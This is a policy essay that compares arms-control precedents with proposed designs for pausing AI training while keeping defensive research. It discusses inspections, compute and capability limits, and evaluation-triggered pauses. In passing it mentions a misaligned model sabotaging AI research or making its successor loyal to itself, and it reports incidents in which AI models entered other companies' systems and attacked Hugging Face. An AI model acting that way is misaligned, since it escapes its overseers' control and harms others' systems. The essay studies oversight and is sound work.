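Governments have exempted defensive work from bans for half a century, so there is a record of how such exemptions turn out. Five cases are relevant to a pause in AI training: the biological weapons treaty, the chemical weapons treaty, the halt in nuclear testing, a US pause on funding certain virus experiments, and the arrangement that keeps the last official stocks of smallpox in two laboratories. In all five, some people kept doing work close to what was forbidden, and outsiders wanted to know that they were staying within the rules.

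### Biological weapons: a purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. The UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*, lists 189 member states. They may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins except for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a laboratory can grow anthrax to test a vaccine or a detector. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the ban covers only types and quantities that these purposes cannot justify. The treaty sets no numerical limits, so whether a laboratory may keep a given amount of anthrax depends largely on what it is for.

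Equipment is no easier to classify. When Switzerland joined the Biological Weapons Convention, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban covered, because hardly any equipment is useful only for biological weapons. The United States objected and proposed that the ban cover devices whose design shows they are meant for such weapons. The ICRC comments that few devices would meet that test.

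The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can ask for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, which had a veto, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while a member of the treaty. Much of the programme belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose institutes also worked on vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists argued over that explanation until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Western governments learned how big the programme was mainly from defectors.

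When a treaty judges work by its purpose but has no inspectors, an honest country also can't prove that its purpose is defensive. In the late 1990s the CIA built a copy of a Soviet anthrax bomblet and tested it, without live anthrax, to see how well it would spread spores. The aim was defensive, but the treaty bans devices designed to spread germs in war, and American officials disagreed about whether the copy was one. A foreign government that discovered it would have had only America's word that the aim was defensive.

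Defensive programmes carry their own risk. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence inconclusive. If the FBI was right, a defensive programme gave the attacker his skills, material and access.

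Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when members set up a working group to break what Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini called a 21-year deadlock. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), an observer's report on the talks, records that by August delegates had agreed or nearly agreed 93.5% of their draft, but the text on verification was a list of topics that later discussions might cover.

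The group had five working days left, scheduled for 7–11 December 2026 (CBW Events, 2025). Bencini warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfers of materials and expertise among the most contested questions. Some countries want easier access for peaceful use, and others want to keep the right to refuse transfers. After half a century, the convention's members still disagree about how to treat civilian work that could contribute to a weapon.

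### Chemical weapons: caps, declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and amounts that fit that use. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that this rule covers even chemicals that nobody has discovered yet. The rule also makes quantity evidence of intent, so a country couldn't justify holding 50 tonnes of sarin by saying it was testing gas masks.

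For the most dangerous chemicals, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, the treaty sets numbers. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces them:

- A country may hold at most one tonne in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and may acquire at most one tonne a year.
- Its main production site must be a single small facility, with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres.
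- One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- Further facilities may make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine.
- A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research or medicine need not declare it. This exception does not cover protective work.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a drug researcher can make 50 g of a nerve agent without inspection, but someone who makes the same amount to test a gas mask must do so at one of two declared and inspected sites. The negotiators apparently regarded defence as the permitted purpose closest to attack. A pause that exempted whatever a company called safety research would wrongly reverse this by controlling defensive work less strictly than other research.

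A country must describe a new facility at least 180 days before it opens, report each year what it made and used, and forecast the next year's production. At the 10 kg facilities, inspectors check that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted any of the chemicals. The rules can be clumsy. For example, both governments must give 30 days' notice before one sends any of these chemicals to the other, and members later had to waive the waiting period for tiny medical samples of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.

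The caps can allow useful defensive work and still prevent armies from building chemical arsenals, because an arsenal has to be large. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 193 members. If each held the full tonne it is allowed, the total would be less than 0.3% of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members have declared and destroyed. A tonne is still enough for terrorism, so stopping small groups is left to the police. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with a few litres of impure sarin.

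Routine inspections cover only the chemicals on the treaty's lists. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. Using it as a weapon was illegal under the purpose rule, but the lists did not include Novichoks until 2020, so routine inspections did not cover them before then. If a pause relied on a list of known training techniques, its inspections would similarly not cover techniques missing from the list.

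Late declarations have also been a problem. Trapp reports that nearly a third of members' first declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, more than two years after the treaty took effect, often because governments were unprepared or did not know what the treaty required of them. The OPCW treated most such cases as administrative failings and offered help. Under an AI agreement with a response window of a year or less, as in Gan's model, a government could not wait two years to learn whether a missing declaration was due to carelessness or cheating.

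### The inspection that nobody requests

Inspectors supervised the destruction of all declared chemical stockpiles by 2023, but they were much less successful with weapons that countries hid. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of air strikes, after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). The OPCW removed the declared stock, but Syrian forces attacked civilians with sarin again in 2017.

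In May 2026, after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, inspectors visited undeclared sites in Syria and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the new government had by then arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Syria had belonged to the chemical weapons treaty for years, but it took a change of government to give inspectors this access.

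The treaty allows any member in this situation to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote. But Scher notes that no member has ever made such a request. The United States did not ask for one even though it repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's early years.

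Trapp thinks members held back over Syria because the political risks seemed too great and because an inspection that went badly could have damaged the procedure itself. The council had granted a stronger power in Syria's case, under which inspectors were to visit any site a member named unless the OPCW's head judged it unwarranted or consultation settled the matter. No member used that power either. Instead, the OPCW sent missions with Syria's consent. These missions could do only what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and opponents could easily accuse them of bias.

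*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested such an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing three sites. One target was a research centre in Damascus that OPCW inspectors had visited the year before without finding banned activity. An inspection might have found nothing again, but it would have produced evidence that other countries could examine.

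Six of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, but the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a reason not to rely on them. The right to request these inspections may have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure this. Governments have found it easier to make accusations, or even drop bombs, than to request an inspection that might embarrass them.

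The inspection procedure would also need to be faster. Under the chemical treaty, the inspected country can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it into the site. Traces of nerve agent can survive in concrete for much longer. A large cluster of chips would be hard to remove in four and a half days without anyone noticing, but a research team could delete its code in a minute.

### Nuclear testing: one banned act and a large permitted programme

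The halt in nuclear testing began with separate national decisions. The Soviet Union last tested a weapon in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, when countries began to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but laboratories may still design weapons, simulate them on computers and run "subcritical" experiments, in which the nuclear material never sustains a chain reaction.

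American laboratories ran a large programme called stockpile stewardship to keep old nuclear warheads reliable without exploding them. In 1995 President Bill Clinton made giving up tests conditional on the government funding stewardship, keeping the laboratories attractive to leading scientists, preserving a basic ability to resume testing, and improving its monitoring of other countries. Each condition addressed a domestic concern about what the country would lose under a test ban. The Senate still rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, but the programme survived and the moratorium held.

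Stewardship shows that a weapons laboratory can stay busy and competent for decades without nuclear tests. Laboratory directors have reported on the condition of the stockpile every year, and in 2022 the programme's largest laser produced a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser had delivered to the target. India suspected from the start that such work would let nuclear powers improve their arsenals under a test ban, and gave that as one reason for refusing to sign. The suspicion had some basis, since the United States deployed a lower-yield version of a submarine warhead around the end of 2019 without a nuclear test, although the warhead was a modification of a tested design. A test ban seems to slow the development of new weapons a good deal without stopping improvement.

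More than 300 stations monitor compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by recording vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles and gases. They operate even though the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests without needing North Korea's permission, because the signals from an explosion cross borders.

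On-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot begin until it enters into force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of its council would have to vote for an inspection, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless most of that convention's council votes against it. Monitoring stations may miss very small nuclear tests. The United States has accused Russia of conducting some, but inspectors cannot visit the sites to check. The testing moratorium also lasts only as long as each government chooses to observe it. In October 2025 President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and his energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

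### Virus experiments: a pause with exemptions case by case

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Several laboratory accidents that summer had made the risk harder to dismiss, including one that may have exposed dozens of government staff to live anthrax. Some gain-of-function experiments help researchers develop vaccines.

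The National Institutes of Health, the main funder, stopped 21 projects. After a closer look, it let ten continue, while the other eleven, eight on influenza and three on MERS, had to wait until the pause ended in December 2017. The pause's definition initially covered efforts to adapt MERS to mice, which vaccine researchers wanted because ordinary mice don't catch the disease. Reviewing 21 projects one by one was manageable, but automated alignment researchers can propose far more methods.

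Checking compliance relied heavily on scientists' reports about their own work. In 2016 the NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, continue modifying bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, China. If a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, EcoHealth had to stop and report it. In 2021 the NIH said that one modified virus had made mice sicker than the original did, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth disputed that. The NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have become it. A limit on measured results was a sensible condition, but it relied on EcoHealth, which wanted to continue the work, to monitor those results.

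The pause applied only to federal money, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue. In 2017 the government replaced it with case-by-case review of the riskiest proposals, and in 2024 it announced broader rules, due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, ended that funding in countries such as China and Iran, and required a new policy within 120 days. The government missed that deadline. Meanwhile the NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. Eleven years after the first pause, officials and scientists were still arguing about which experiments count as gain-of-function research.

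### Smallpox: two laboratories and no end date

After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. Only two official stocks remain, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian institute in Siberia. A WHO committee reviews research proposals that use the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both laboratories periodically. Other laboratories may not hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material.

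This research contributed to tecovirimat, an antiviral drug that American regulators approved in 2018, and to a safer vaccine that health services later used against mpox, a related disease. The developers tested the drug in animals infected with related viruses, and needed live smallpox virus mainly to confirm that the drug also worked against it.

But the exemption has proved hard to end. Experts advising the WHO recommended destroying the stocks by the end of 1993. Member states postponed this several times, then in 1999 approved "temporary" retention for research, and no destruction date is in force. Unfinished work on drugs and tests kept providing reasons for delay. Some of those reasons were good, but those best able to judge whether the research is still necessary are often the researchers doing it.

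The official count was also wrong. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. The Russian case is more troubling because Vector once belonged to Biopreparat, and the defector Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of that organisation, said it had worked on smallpox as a weapon. The WHO could supervise the official stock without learning what the same country was doing elsewhere.

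### AI compared with the five precedents

The table compares large training runs and algorithm research with these activities. It also includes the production of nuclear material, which AI treaty proposals often use as a model. The entries are judgements, and some are rough.

| Activity | Physical trace | Smallest dangerous violation | Overlap with civilian use | Time from violation to harm | Does the defender need it? |
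|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | Detectable across borders | One explosion | None now | Months or years, until a new weapon is ready | No, with enough old test data |
| Making nuclear material | Large plants, radiation | About 8 kg of plutonium | Considerable, through nuclear power | Weeks or months | No |
| Making chemical weapons | Factories and residues | Kilograms for terrorists, many tonnes for an army | Large | Days or months | Yes, in small amounts |
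| Making or enhancing germs | Small, in ordinary laboratories | One vial | Very large | Days or weeks after release | Often the germ, seldom an enhanced one |
| Keeping smallpox secretly | Almost none | One vial | None | Weeks after release | For a few tests |
| Large AI training run | Thousands of chips, megawatts of power | Depends on the limit, and falls as methods improve | Very large | Weeks or months of training, then possibly hours | Disputed |
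| AI algorithm research | A few chips | Sometimes one good idea | Very large | Months, usually after a larger run | Sometimes |

### Where large training runs resemble nuclear material

Trapp explains that inspectors can keep accounts of a dangerous material when the items are few, easy to detect and made from inputs that someone can control. He thinks this approach suits nuclear material but not most chemicals, so chemical inspectors rely more on risk assessments and spot checks. AI chips are fairly similar to nuclear material in this respect, since few firms make them and a large training run needs thousands of them.

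The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is in a form someone could quickly use. A compute limit with a deadline for detecting violations would work similarly.

Nuclear material accounts have the same weakness as a laboratory's compute logs, because a small unexplained percentage can be a large amount. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, 80 kg could go missing unnoticed, which is enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and frequent visits.

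The nuclear comparison first fails on the threshold, because a compute limit needs regular revision. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, and the agency's figure has lasted for decades. Civilian use is also harder to separate in AI, because the chips that serve customers can also train a frontier model, whereas most power reactors run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb.

Existing models resemble a stock of partly enriched uranium. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes well over half of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with a large stock can quickly enrich it the rest of the way. A company that enters a pause with a pretrained frontier model has also done most of the expensive work, and post-training might make the model much more capable. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore limited its stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges.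 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* applies the same logic by capping further training of existing models separately from new runs.

The analogy with nuclear accounting fails for model weights because they can be copied. Inspectors can use accounts to detect a theft of plutonium because the plutonium is gone. If someone copies a model's weights, the owner still has them, and every chip and hour of compute is still in the records. Inspectors can count chips much as they count nuclear material, but weights need the kind of protection that governments give to weapon designs, because inspectors cannot recover either after a leak.

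### Where algorithm research resembles biology

Algorithm research is closer to biology because it needs little equipment and looks much like legitimate work. A Biopreparat institute could hide weapons research among vaccine work, and an AI laboratory could likewise hide capability research among alignment experiments. In both fields, the staff who best understand the danger are also the most able to create it. The Ivins case, if the FBI was right, is a reason not to trust a programme just because its purpose is defensive.

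Controls on AI have an important advantage over controls on biology, because chip monitoring provides a second barrier that can catch some violations after research controls have failed. A better training method does nothing until someone runs it, often on a great many chips, whereas a germ multiplies by itself, so a single vial can start an epidemic. This advantage will shrink as smaller clusters become able to train dangerous models.

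AI is the harder case in other respects. The deaths in Sverdlovsk drew attention to a secret programme that no inspector could visit, but a secret discovery about training would cause no illness that could expose it. The incentives also differ. Germs are unreliable weapons that can infect the side that uses them, and President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969 partly because nuclear weapons made it seem unnecessary. Most countries may have kept the biological treaty mainly because they had little wish to break it. The largest companies and two of the most powerful governments in the world want better AI very much, so a treaty that relied on stated purposes would probably work less well for AI than it has for biology.

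Biology is starting to face the problem of copying too. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Since the smallpox genome is public, destroying the two official stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. Turning a sequence into a virus still takes a skilled laboratory and months of work, whereas anyone with suitable chips and ordinary software can run a model whose weights are on the internet. The smallpox arrangement could work for a dangerous model held in only a few secure places, but not for one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

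### What defenders need

The precedents differ most from AI in whether defenders need what is banned. Chemical defenders need grams or kilograms of nerve agent, and the chemical weapons treaty can allow this because a small sample does not bring a country much closer to an arsenal. A small training run is similar if its results apply only at small scale. If it produces a better method that someone can later use at full scale, an inspector can learn little about the danger from the size of the run.

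Stockpile stewardship is an encouraging precedent for work on existing models. Its scientists could draw on more than a thousand American nuclear tests, and they were looking after weapons of the kinds they had tested. Evaluators who study a frozen model are in a similar position. But alignment researchers also have to prepare for models that nobody has built, and they have no comparable record to draw on for that work.

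AI training could also resume much faster than nuclear testing. For much of the testing moratorium, the United States planned to be able to test again within two to three years. That gave rivals time to respond if they noticed preparations, while reassuring Americans who feared being left behind. A company that kept its chips and staff could restart training in days, which would reassure its own government but alarm rivals.

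## Designs for a pause that keeps defensive research and evaluation

Proposals for a pause differ mainly in which parts of a laboratory's work they let continue. The seven designs below are listed from strictest to loosest, but the order is approximate because a mild rule that lasts ten years may stop more work than a harsh one that lasts six weeks.

### 1. Serve existing models and stop everything else

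The simplest rule lets companies use their chips only to run existing models for outside customers, and any spare chips must sit idle. The AI Futures Project suggests this for the United States until the government has something better ready. The rule is less painful than it sounds because companies would still earn revenue.

Only customers could still do defensive work. A hospital could pay for a model to look for flaws in the hospital's software, and an outside evaluator could test the model through the ordinary service. The company's own alignment researchers would get no compute, because even studying a frozen model doesn't serve a customer. The AI Futures Project would like to add an allowance for safety research, but expects regulators to have trouble distinguishing it from capability research.

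A company could also get around the rule by having a friendly customer use the model to generate training data, then buying the data for use after the pause. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use. Auditors with the same access as employees would check that the customers were genuine.

Auditors might not be enough between rival countries, and the AI Futures Project thinks unprepared governments might have to switch off most of their AI chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that replacing the fast cables between server racks would be cheaper. The existing cables carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and the replacements would carry 100 megabytes a second.

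In the simplest kind of large training run, the racks exchange an update for every weight at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per step. The fast cables could carry it in half a second, but the slow ones would take 33 minutes, so in a run of 100,000 steps the transfers alone would take more than six years. Text is much smaller, so even at 100 kilobytes a second, a stricter limit the article also considers, a rack could send about 25,000 tokens every second.

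Engineers can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often, so the six years is not guaranteed. A rack also holds the equivalent of about 100 H100s with fast connections between them, which is enough to finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in three days. Replacing the cables therefore works more like a compute limit than a ban on all training.

### 2. Allow everything below a compute limit

A government could ban training runs above a fixed number of FLOP and allow smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals with various thresholds up to 10^27 FLOP. A university could study deliberately flawed small models without a licence, and evaluators could fine-tune models to bring out hidden abilities. Nobody would have to judge the purpose of a run. The main loss would be safety methods that researchers can test only at large scale. Inspectors would have to measure the compute used in declared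 runs and look for hidden clusters.

Capability researchers would have the same freedom, and many of their ideas need very little compute. A limit on training also leaves inference unrestricted, so a laboratory could still run thousands of AI agents to look for better training methods. Barnett and colleagues cite uncontrolled automated AI research as a reason governments may need to restrict inference too.

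A lower limit also means that a developer who cheats has to scale up further from the runs it has experience with. A developer that has been legally training models with 10^26 FLOP has already solved most of the engineering problems of a 10^27 FLOP run. One that has been held to 10^24 FLOP would need to scale up a thousandfold to reach the same size, and would probably meet failures that had not occurred in its smaller runs.

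### 3. Approve larger runs one by one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines a compute limit with a requirement that American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training runs. Because the inspectors review the plan before a run starts, they can approve an alignment experiment and refuse a capability experiment of the same size, which a compute limit alone would not allow.

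Medium-sized defensive experiments then depend on the reviewers, who may be slow, cautious or hostile. A laboratory with 10,000 H100s could complete about 200 runs of 5 × 10^22 FLOP in a month, and both countries would have to approve every one. They could instead approve a programme of similar experiments for six months at a time, which would greatly reduce paperwork but give the laboratory more room to depart from its plan.

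AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies. They could read the companies' code, work logs, internal messages and chip-use records but could not change anything. According to the article, this access would let them check compliance with rules that depend on quite fine distinctions, such as a ban on AI systems doing research by themselves.

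Inspectors could probably verify such a pause if AI companies gave them enough access. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies that promised friendly outside evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. They would surely be more reluctant to give that access to inspectors from a rival country.

### 4. The hardwired pause

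In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper on using chip design to enforce a pause. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. As these came into service, governments would retire the older chips. The pause could last for a decade or more.

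Training a model means repeatedly working out how each weight should change and then storing the new value. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for this. Such a chip is hard to design because training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The most secure version has an approved model's weights built into its circuits, so no software can alter them. Chips of this kind exist, but few companies want to buy hardware for a model that will soon be out of date. During a long pause, models would stay current for years, so the chips would be a better investment.

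Because a pause would stop training, Eichengreen and colleagues suggest "scientific preserves", internationally controlled sites that would keep some training-capable chips for declared and transparent research. Most defensive research that changes a model's weights would have to move there. In a preserve, an alignment team could retrain a model to be honest, and evaluators could fine-tune one to see what it can do. Outside the preserves, people could still use approved models to repair software or test the models' behaviour. They might not be able to study a model's internal computations, unless the designers of the chip running it had made these readable.

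A preserve would need its own compute limit, since 1,000 H100s can do enough computation in a month to exceed the draft treaty's ban. It would also need spare parts, because companies usually write off AI servers after five or six years. A preserve that ran for ten years would need either a large stock of unused chips or a small, closely guarded production line for the kind of chip the pause is meant to end.

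Safeguards could become harder to repair too. If someone found a reliable way to make a hardwired model help with a biological weapon, its developer could add filters around the model but could not change its weights without replacing the chips.

The case for enforcement is that few companies supply the equipment and that it is conspicuous. Each of ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time* adds that governments can trace a $400 million purchase much more easily than a $40,000 one. Ending the production of training-capable chips would also remove most of the growth in computing power that shortens the response window in Gan's model.

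Existing chips are the weaker part of the plan, because governments would have to find and monitor them until they were retired. Fithian argues that only cheating on an enormous scale would matter. He estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and a run of that size would be very hard to disguise. He also says the verification tools are still in development.

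His estimate describes 2026, but the plan covers ten years. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, it would halve 15 times in a decade, and a cheat could then match Astra in the same time with about three chips. Progress would probably be much slower while nobody could train large models in the open. If each halving took two years, the cheat would need about 3,000 chips. That is still few enough to hide, though going well beyond Astra would take more.

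Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. They also warn that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of existing chips, and that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists. Customers could not easily leave a company whose model was built into most of the world's new chips.

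### 5. Limit what models can do, or how soon researchers may use them

A capability limit lets people train and experiment as long as no model exceeds a stated level of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants companies to promise not to exceed common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

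Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on this in their essay eight days later. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they argue that the first threshold should concern monitoring because a more capable model's behaviour is harder to follow.

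OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage has N tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. Then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and forecast it fairly well, so they could stop before crossing a perplexity limit. This is an advantage over tests of dangerous abilities, which may give no advance warning.

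The measure is hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 2^−500. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first has a perplexity of 2^(500/250), or 4, and the second has a perplexity of 2^(500/200), or about 5.7. Companies could avoid this problem by measuring prediction per character on a shared text, but the text would have to be new to every model.

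Perplexity also misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay within the limit and still make a model much more dangerous through reinforcement learning, so OpenAI would also use other evaluations. Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce the limits. InfoCom adds that the perplexity figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

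Nearly all defensive research could continue under a capability limit, and developers would have a strong reason to fund it, because better monitoring would allow them to pass the first threshold. But researchers could also keep making training cheaper, so a company might be ready to go far beyond the old limit as soon as regulators raised it.

#### Waiting before a model does research

An age limit on models restricts the use of new models without restricting their training. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do or assist AI research. The public would then usually get a new model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The limit would also delay a misaligned model's chance to sabotage that research or make its successor loyal to itself. The delay would matter most if AI research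 was speeding up quickly, since a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest ones.

Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter. He also wants authorities to be able to stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards don't match its capabilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That would give a government the enforcement power that Altman and Brockman leave open. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, prefers an outright ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

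Auditors can easily check a model's age, as long as the law defines when a model is finished. Otherwise a company could declare a model finished, start counting its age, and keep improving it for nine months. Auditors would have more trouble deciding which uses count as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if companies abused them.

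The United States could probably introduce such limits without China for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, so an American slowdown would slow them as well. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

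### 6. Move resources to safety once research becomes too risky

The Institute for Progress's plan would restrict AI research less than any other in the list, except perhaps a purely voluntary pause. It would redirect chips and staff to defensive research once automated research passed a risk threshold, while most designs only try to protect the resources defensive research already has. The institute says that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, summarises the institute's advice. They say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They want preparations that would be useful even if the danger proved small, and that would not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. But the thresholds haven't been set, and if regulators took a year to agree on them, automated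 research might pass them in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project's version would have companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that companies published the code and results from the safety share, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals the design of a frontier model. They would not have to decide whether the work was really about safety. Because of the publication rule, a company that used the safety share for capability research would pay the full cost of work that benefited its competitors.

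The rule would begin with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it. Companies could also meet the rule by donating compute to outside safety groups, which might then be able to use hardware they could never afford.

Suppose a company now gives 50% of its compute to capability research, as in Gan's example. If a fifth of the safety share leaks into capability, capability research would still effectively get 10% of compute under the new rule. By Gan's formula, progress would then fall to about 45% of its former rate, which is a substantial slowdown but far from a pause.

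If a safety team discovers a cheaper way to train models, the AI Futures Project would have auditors make sure the company publishes it, while the draft treaty would have the team report it securely and contain it. Publishing helps prevent one company from gaining a secret advantage over the others, but it is a mistake if the main worry is that someone outside the rules will use the method. A country that has slowed down alone has to worry about both risks.

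The AI Futures Project wants to eventually limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a ceiling such as 1% a month. Companies would then have a reason to do any safety work that lowered their estimate, without anyone having to list permitted projects. But the estimates would depend on judgement, and companies would press the assessors to keep them low. Companies would also have less reason to do research that might reduce risk only years later, because it would do little to lower the next month's estimate.

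### 7. Pause together when a model fails a test

The idea of a pause triggered by evaluations goes back at least to *Coordinated Pausing*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, published in 2023. In its proposal, a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities and, if the model fails, pauses certain research and development. Other developers are told and pause related work. They all study the problem, take precautions, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

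This design depends on evaluation, because test results trigger the pause and help to end it. Other defensive research continues because companies need it to meet the thresholds. Someone has to check that every company runs the tests honestly and that those told to pause do so.

The accidents of 2026 show how useful the warnings could be. If Google knew in May that Gemini had entered other companies' systems, a warning could have let its rivals examine their own test environments before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations after that attack, which is roughly what the scheme would have called for.

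The weakness is that the scheme can respond only to dangers that somebody finds, and a company has little reason to look hard for a failure that would stop its own work.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could also appoint one auditor to test all their models and stop if any model failed. Or a law could require the tests and the pause. The choice among these versions matters because of antitrust law, which the paper identifies as a major obstacle.

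### When competitors agree to stop

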